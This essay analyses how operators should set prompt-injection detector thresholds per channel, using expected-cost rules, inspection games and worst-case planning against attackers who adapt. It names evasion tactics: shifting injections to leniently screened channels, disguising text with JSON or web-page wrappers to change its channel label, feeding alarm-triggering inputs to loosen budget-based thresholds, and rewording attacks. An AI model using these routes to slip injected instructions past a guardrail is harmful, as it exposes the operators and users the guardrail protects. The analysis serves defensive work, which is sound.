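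A longer window gives a steadier estimate but responds more slowly to changes in the rate. YouTube uses the rates from the previous 90 days to decide each day how many views to sample from each band. Barnett suggested that YouTube consider 30 days and routinely compare averages over several periods, because similar averages would indicate a stable rate.

An outdated detector does less harm to a sampled estimate than to one based on scores alone. When Dobi and colleagues made their simulated risk score much worse at separating violations from other content, the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the estimate stayed unbiased because the human labels and selection weights still corrected for the score's mistakes.

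Operators also have to keep the definition of an attack constant or record when it changes. Google's *Transparency Report* says YouTube's rate will rise if its guidelines expand to cover new kinds of content. A guardrail team would see a similar rise if it began to count hidden advertising prompts as injections. To measure how much of a rise comes from the new definition, reviewers can relabel a sample from an earlier month under the new rules and compare the result with the original one.

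## When attackers respond to the thresholds

The expected-cost rule gives the most lenient thresholds to the channels with the fewest attacks. It assumes that a channel's threshold doesn't affect its base rate, but attackers decide how many attacks to send through each channel. If more of their attacks get through in a channel with a lenient threshold, they may move there, which would raise its base rate.

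Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating an opponent who can react as if they were part of nature. Staying at home doesn't change the chance of rain, but police can respond when drivers speed because they think the police are probably elsewhere. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, make the same objection to setting intrusion detectors by expected cost, because hackers change their behaviour in response to the settings.

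### The argument and the attackers it fits

For guardrails, the argument has four premises:

1. The operator gives quiet channels more lenient thresholds.
2. Attackers can reach the same assistant through several channels.
3. They can tell, at least roughly, where more of their attacks succeed.
4. Switching costs them less than the extra successes are worth.

If all four hold, attackers move to the quiet channel, its base rate rises, and the threshold is then too lenient.

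The third premise fits an attacker who asks an assistant to forward a contract, because the attacker can see whether the contract arrives. It also fits a chatbot visitor, who sees a refusal at once. It is a much worse fit for a site owner who hides a line telling scrapers to write nonsense, because the owner never learns what effect the line had.

Attackers can also switch to some channels more easily than others. Rewording an emailed instruction as a product review or a calendar entry is easy, but getting the same words onto a bank's website is hard. How attackers respond to a threshold also depends on how many assistants read their text. Someone who emails one company has reason to care about that company's thresholds, while the author of a public web page may reach hundreds of assistants and hardly notice if one operator changes a setting.

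The argument is therefore strongest for targeted attacks on a particular organisation. These are probably a small share of all injections, but they can do the most harm.

### An inspection game

Game theorists study this kind of problem with inspection games. Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007) use a textbook version in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, in which a worker chooses whether to work or shirk and a firm chooses whether to inspect. An inspection costs the firm h, and a worker caught shirking loses the wage w. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the worker shirks with probability h/w. At that rate, an inspection saves the firm an average of h in wages, which equals its cost.

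In the guardrail version, the operator chooses whether to screen an input, meaning to run the detector and block what it flags. Screening prevents an expected loss of π·TPR·C_FN per input and adds false alarms that cost (1 − π)·FPR·C_FP. The two are equal when:

π/(1 − π) = FPR·C_FP / (TPR·C_FN)

For the running example's detector at a cost ratio of 100, this is 0.01/(0.9 × 100), or 1 to 9,000, which is about 111 attacks per million inputs. That is the same break-even rate as before, but here the attack rate also settles there. If attacks are rarer, the operator saves money by not screening, so more attacks succeed and more attackers arrive. If attacks are more common, screening saves money, so more attacks fail and some attackers leave.

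Attackers have a break-even point too. Suppose a successful attack is worth b, an attempt costs k, and the operator screens a share y of inputs. The attacker breaks even when (1 − y·TPR)·b = k. If an attempt costs half of what success is worth and the TPR is 0.9, the attacker breaks even when the operator screens 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, of inputs.

The equilibrium attack rate has to leave the operator indifferent between screening and not screening, so it depends on the operator's costs. If false alarms become twice as costly, the attack rate doubles to about 1 in 4,500, but the operator still screens 56% of inputs. If the cost of an attempt rises from 50% to 70% of the attacker's gain, the operator screens only 33% of inputs, and the attack rate stays the same.

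That last result is surprising, and it depends on both sides playing the game only once. Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated such models in *Crime and Punishment*, where Bianco argued for a repeated game. A repeated game seems more realistic for a guardrail that the same attackers can test every day.

#### Committing to screen

The operator does better by committing to a screening rate that attackers can observe. Van Binsbergen and Marx note that if a firm commits to inspecting slightly more often than the equilibrium rate, the worker never shirks. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership.

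In the guardrail example, the operator's loss in the equilibrium without commitment is equivalent to about 11,100 false alarms per million inputs. If the operator commits to screening just over 56% of inputs, attacks stop and the only remaining loss is about 5,600 false alarms per million inputs.

A low base rate may result from the screening itself. An operator who applies the expected-cost rule to that measured rate and relaxes the threshold could bring the attacks back.

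#### When attempts are cheap

Screening can't deter an attacker whose attempts cost almost nothing. With a TPR of 90%, one attack in ten succeeds even when the operator screens everything, so an attempt is profitable if it costs less than a tenth of the gain. Sending an email costs far less than that in most cases. The attack rate then depends on how many attackers there are, and the operator can treat it as fixed, as in the expected-cost rule.

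Fraud differs from injection because a fraudster who is caught usually faces a penalty, while an attacker whose injection is blocked can usually try again. In a game that van Binsbergen and Marx take from *Configuration of Detection Software*, a firm sets its detection rate equal to the gain from fraud divided by the penalty, and fraud stops.

Attackers may still switch channels when each attempt takes little money or effort. An attacker who can send only a limited number of messages, or who doesn't want to alert the target, will prefer the channel where more of those messages succeed.

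The web measurements also give little support to the simple game. If web attackers responded to an operator like the one in the example, injections in an unscreened channel should rise to about 111 per million pages. Khodayari and colleagues found about 8. Their search may have missed most injections, but probably few web attackers respond this way either, since no single operator's choice matters much to them.

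#### Does the operator need game theory?

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan found that firms usually incur lower costs when they use game theory to set a detector, because the expected-cost approach often makes it too strict or too lenient. When the two approaches give similar settings, the expected-cost approach does as well or better. It also requires only the probability of attack, whereas game theory requires the attackers' gains and costs, which are hard to estimate.

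Van Binsbergen and Marx reply that ordinary decision analysis gives the same answer if the defender moves first and models how the opponent will respond. For a guardrail, this means replacing the single base rate in the expected-cost rule with an estimate of the base rate at each threshold. Nobody can estimate those rates precisely, but even a rough guess that attacks would double at a lenient setting is better than assuming attackers won't respond.

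The simple game also leaves out mistakes and timing. Gao, Zhong and Mei (2013), in *A game-theory approach to configuration of detection software with decision errors*, allow for each side's actions to differ from its decisions. According to *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992), the rates of false alarms and missed violations are enough to determine the inspector's procedure only if neither side cares about timing. Timing matters for guardrails because an operator who re-estimates base rates every quarter could leave a lenient channel open to attackers for up to three months.

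### Thresholds that allow for a change in the base rate

An operator who can't predict attackers' responses can choose a threshold that works reasonably well across a range of base rates. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, model this choice as a game in which the intruder picks the base rate from a range and the defender picks the operating point that minimises the resulting loss. They expect the intruder's best choice to be the top of the range in most practical cases, so the defender should set the threshold for that rate.

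They also propose a graph, the intrusion detector operating characteristic (IDOC), which plots the true positive rate against precision with a separate curve for each plausible base rate. An operator can use it to see how a threshold would perform if the base rate changed.

#### An example with two channels

Suppose an assistant reads a million emails and a million tool outputs a month. The emails contain 1,000 attacks and the tool outputs contain 100. In both channels, the detector has the bell-curve scores from the previous section and the cost ratio is 100. The expected-cost rule then gives a TPR of 87.8% in email and 70.1% in tool outputs, so an attack is about 2.5 times as likely to get through in a tool output as in an email.

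If all the email attackers notice this and switch to tool outputs, that channel will contain 1,100 attacks. The table compares the expected-cost rule with three alternatives for tool outputs. The 90% minimum and the 0.5% budget are arbitrary.

| Threshold for tool outputs | FPR | TPR | Cost with 100 attacks | Cost with 1,100 attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected-cost rule at the current rate | 0.10% | 70.1% | 4,000 | 33,900 |
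| Set for the worst rate, 1,100 per million | 0.79% | 88.3% | 9,000 | 20,700 |
| Minimum TPR of 90% | 1.00% | 90.0% | 11,000 | 21,000 |
| False-positive budget of 0.5% | 0.50% | 84.9% | 6,500 | 21,600 |

The worst-rate threshold costs 5,000 more than the expected-cost rule if no attackers move and saves about 13,200 if they all do. If the threshold had no effect on attackers' choices, it would be worth using only when the chance that they all move was above about 27%.

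The threshold affects which channel attackers choose. At a TPR of 88.3%, tool outputs are no easier to attack than email, so attackers have no reason to switch, and the total for both channels is about 28,500. Under the expected-cost rule, the total would be 23,500 if attackers stayed with email, but 41,200 if the lenient threshold led them to switch to tool outputs.

The false-positive budget gives most of the same protection at half the extra cost, although it leaves attackers a small reason to switch. On an IDOC graph, the expected-cost threshold would have a precision of 6% at the current rate and 43% after the move. An operator who didn't know that 11 times as many attacks were now getting through could mistake the rise in precision for an improvement.

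#### How wide the range should be

Preparing for every possible base rate is far too cautious. With the same detector and costs, the threshold with the best worst-case result across all base rates would flag about 22% of harmless inputs. It would be the right threshold for a channel in which 30% of inputs were attacks.

Cárdenas and colleagues analyse a similar case with "watchdogs", network nodes that check whether their neighbours forward messages. Each watchdog has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 50%, and misses and false alarms are treated as equally bad. Its best strategy is to ignore a random one in five of its alarms. Its error rate is then 40% whatever share of messages the neighbours drop, so attackers can't raise it by changing how often they attack, but it doesn't fall when attacks are rare either. The researchers acknowledge that an operator who prepares for a worst case that never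 happens may have chosen a poor setting.

In a test on recorded computer activity, Cárdenas and colleagues chose a threshold using two weeks of data and expected a cost of 0.028 per program run. On three other weeks, the cost was 0.069, even though attacks were less common. When they instead assumed more missed attacks and new kinds of false alarm, they chose a different threshold, which had a cost of only 0.027 on those three weeks. They didn't assume a higher base rate, so the test supports allowing for worse error rates more than it supports planning for a surge in attacks.

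#### What attackers can do to each alternative

Intruders can also influence the error rates. Cárdenas and colleagues describe an intruder who sends inputs that trigger alarms but look harmless to staff. If a guardrail operator regularly resets the threshold to meet a false-positive budget on recent traffic, such inputs would raise the threshold and let real attacks through. Using an older reference sample, or limiting how many inputs any one sender contributes, would make this harder.

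The operator measures the TPR on known attacks, so a minimum TPR isn't guaranteed to hold for attacks with new wordings. A worst-rate threshold also depends on the TPR, and the operator has to guess the highest base rate as well. If the same people attack every channel, the total number of attacks across all channels, as in the example, is a reasonable starting point for that guess.

### Whether the channel label can be trusted

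Separate thresholds also give attackers a reason to make text from one channel pass for text from another. Even without an attacker, text often travels through several channels:

- An employee forwards a stranger's email, so the message comes from a colleague but the words don't.
- A user pastes a web page into chat.
- A file-search tool returns a document that first arrived as an email attachment.

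A wrong channel label is dangerous when it makes the threshold more lenient. With scores calibrated on equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, the thresholds at a cost ratio of 100 were 0.50 for chat, 0.91 for email and 0.9992 for web pages. The invoice email in the opening example scored 0.97, so the application would block it as an email but let it through as a web page. A web page pasted into chat gets a stricter threshold than it would on the web, which causes more false alarms but doesn't help an attacker.

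An attacker could exploit this if the application guessed the channel from the text. Wrapping the invoice email in a web page's headings and menus might change the guess.

Shire and Kim suggest that separate thresholds for different sources or structures might reduce false alarms where a single threshold can't. But they say that nobody has tested this on their benchmark and that attackers who control the structure might gain a new way past the detector. Their best detector flagged 72% of harmless security-related prompts wrapped in JSON, a common data format, and 92% of those with an instruction-like prefix. A more lenient threshold for JSON would remove many of these false alarms, but an attacker can add a JSON wrapper in seconds.

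The application should therefore assign the label itself when it fetches the text, according to which mail server, website or tool supplied it. It can then follow a few rules:

- Keep the original label when text moves between tools, so that an attachment still counts as email after a file search.
- Split mixed inputs where possible and compare each part with its own threshold.
- Use the strictest threshold among the known sources when an input can't be split.
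- Treat pasted text as having an unknown source, and give unknown sources a strict threshold.

The forged conversation histories in Kaya and colleagues' study show that labels from the user's side should be treated with as much suspicion as the text.

Even a correct channel label shows only how a text arrived, which doesn't identify who wrote it. If an application can't distinguish a shop's own text from a customer's review, it should use a threshold suited to the least trusted person who can write through that channel.

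### How much attackers adapt in practice

Attackers can also stay in one channel and change their wording. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

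These success rates are for attacks on whole defenses, so an operator can't convert them into a detector's TPR. But published TPRs on fixed attacks are clearly too high to expect against a determined attacker. If rewording cut the example detector's TPR from 90% to 10%, screening would be worth much less when the operator most needed it. The break-even attack rate in the inspection game would rise from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

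Many attacks seen so far are static templates, including most of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. The attackers don't seem to test which templates work and revise them. For this kind of attack, last month's base rate is a reasonable guide to next month's.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because a search for known phrases finds templates much more easily than attacks written for one target. Attackers also have little reason to revise a template that few assistants block, so wider use of guardrails could lead them to revise more.

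Security companies' attack counts are a poor test of whether attackers switch channels. In Microsoft's figures, phishing through Teams rose from March to April 2026, and business email compromise also peaked in April. The rise in Teams phishing might reflect a move away from email, but larger campaigns could have raised both.

An operator can test this better by tightening the email threshold for a random half of its users and comparing attacks in the other channels between the two halves. Reviewers should count the attacks in random samples, because attackers who switch channels may also change their wording to avoid the detector. A shift as large as the one in the example would be easy to see, because reviewers would expect to find about one attack in 10,000 tool outputs before it and 11 afterwards.
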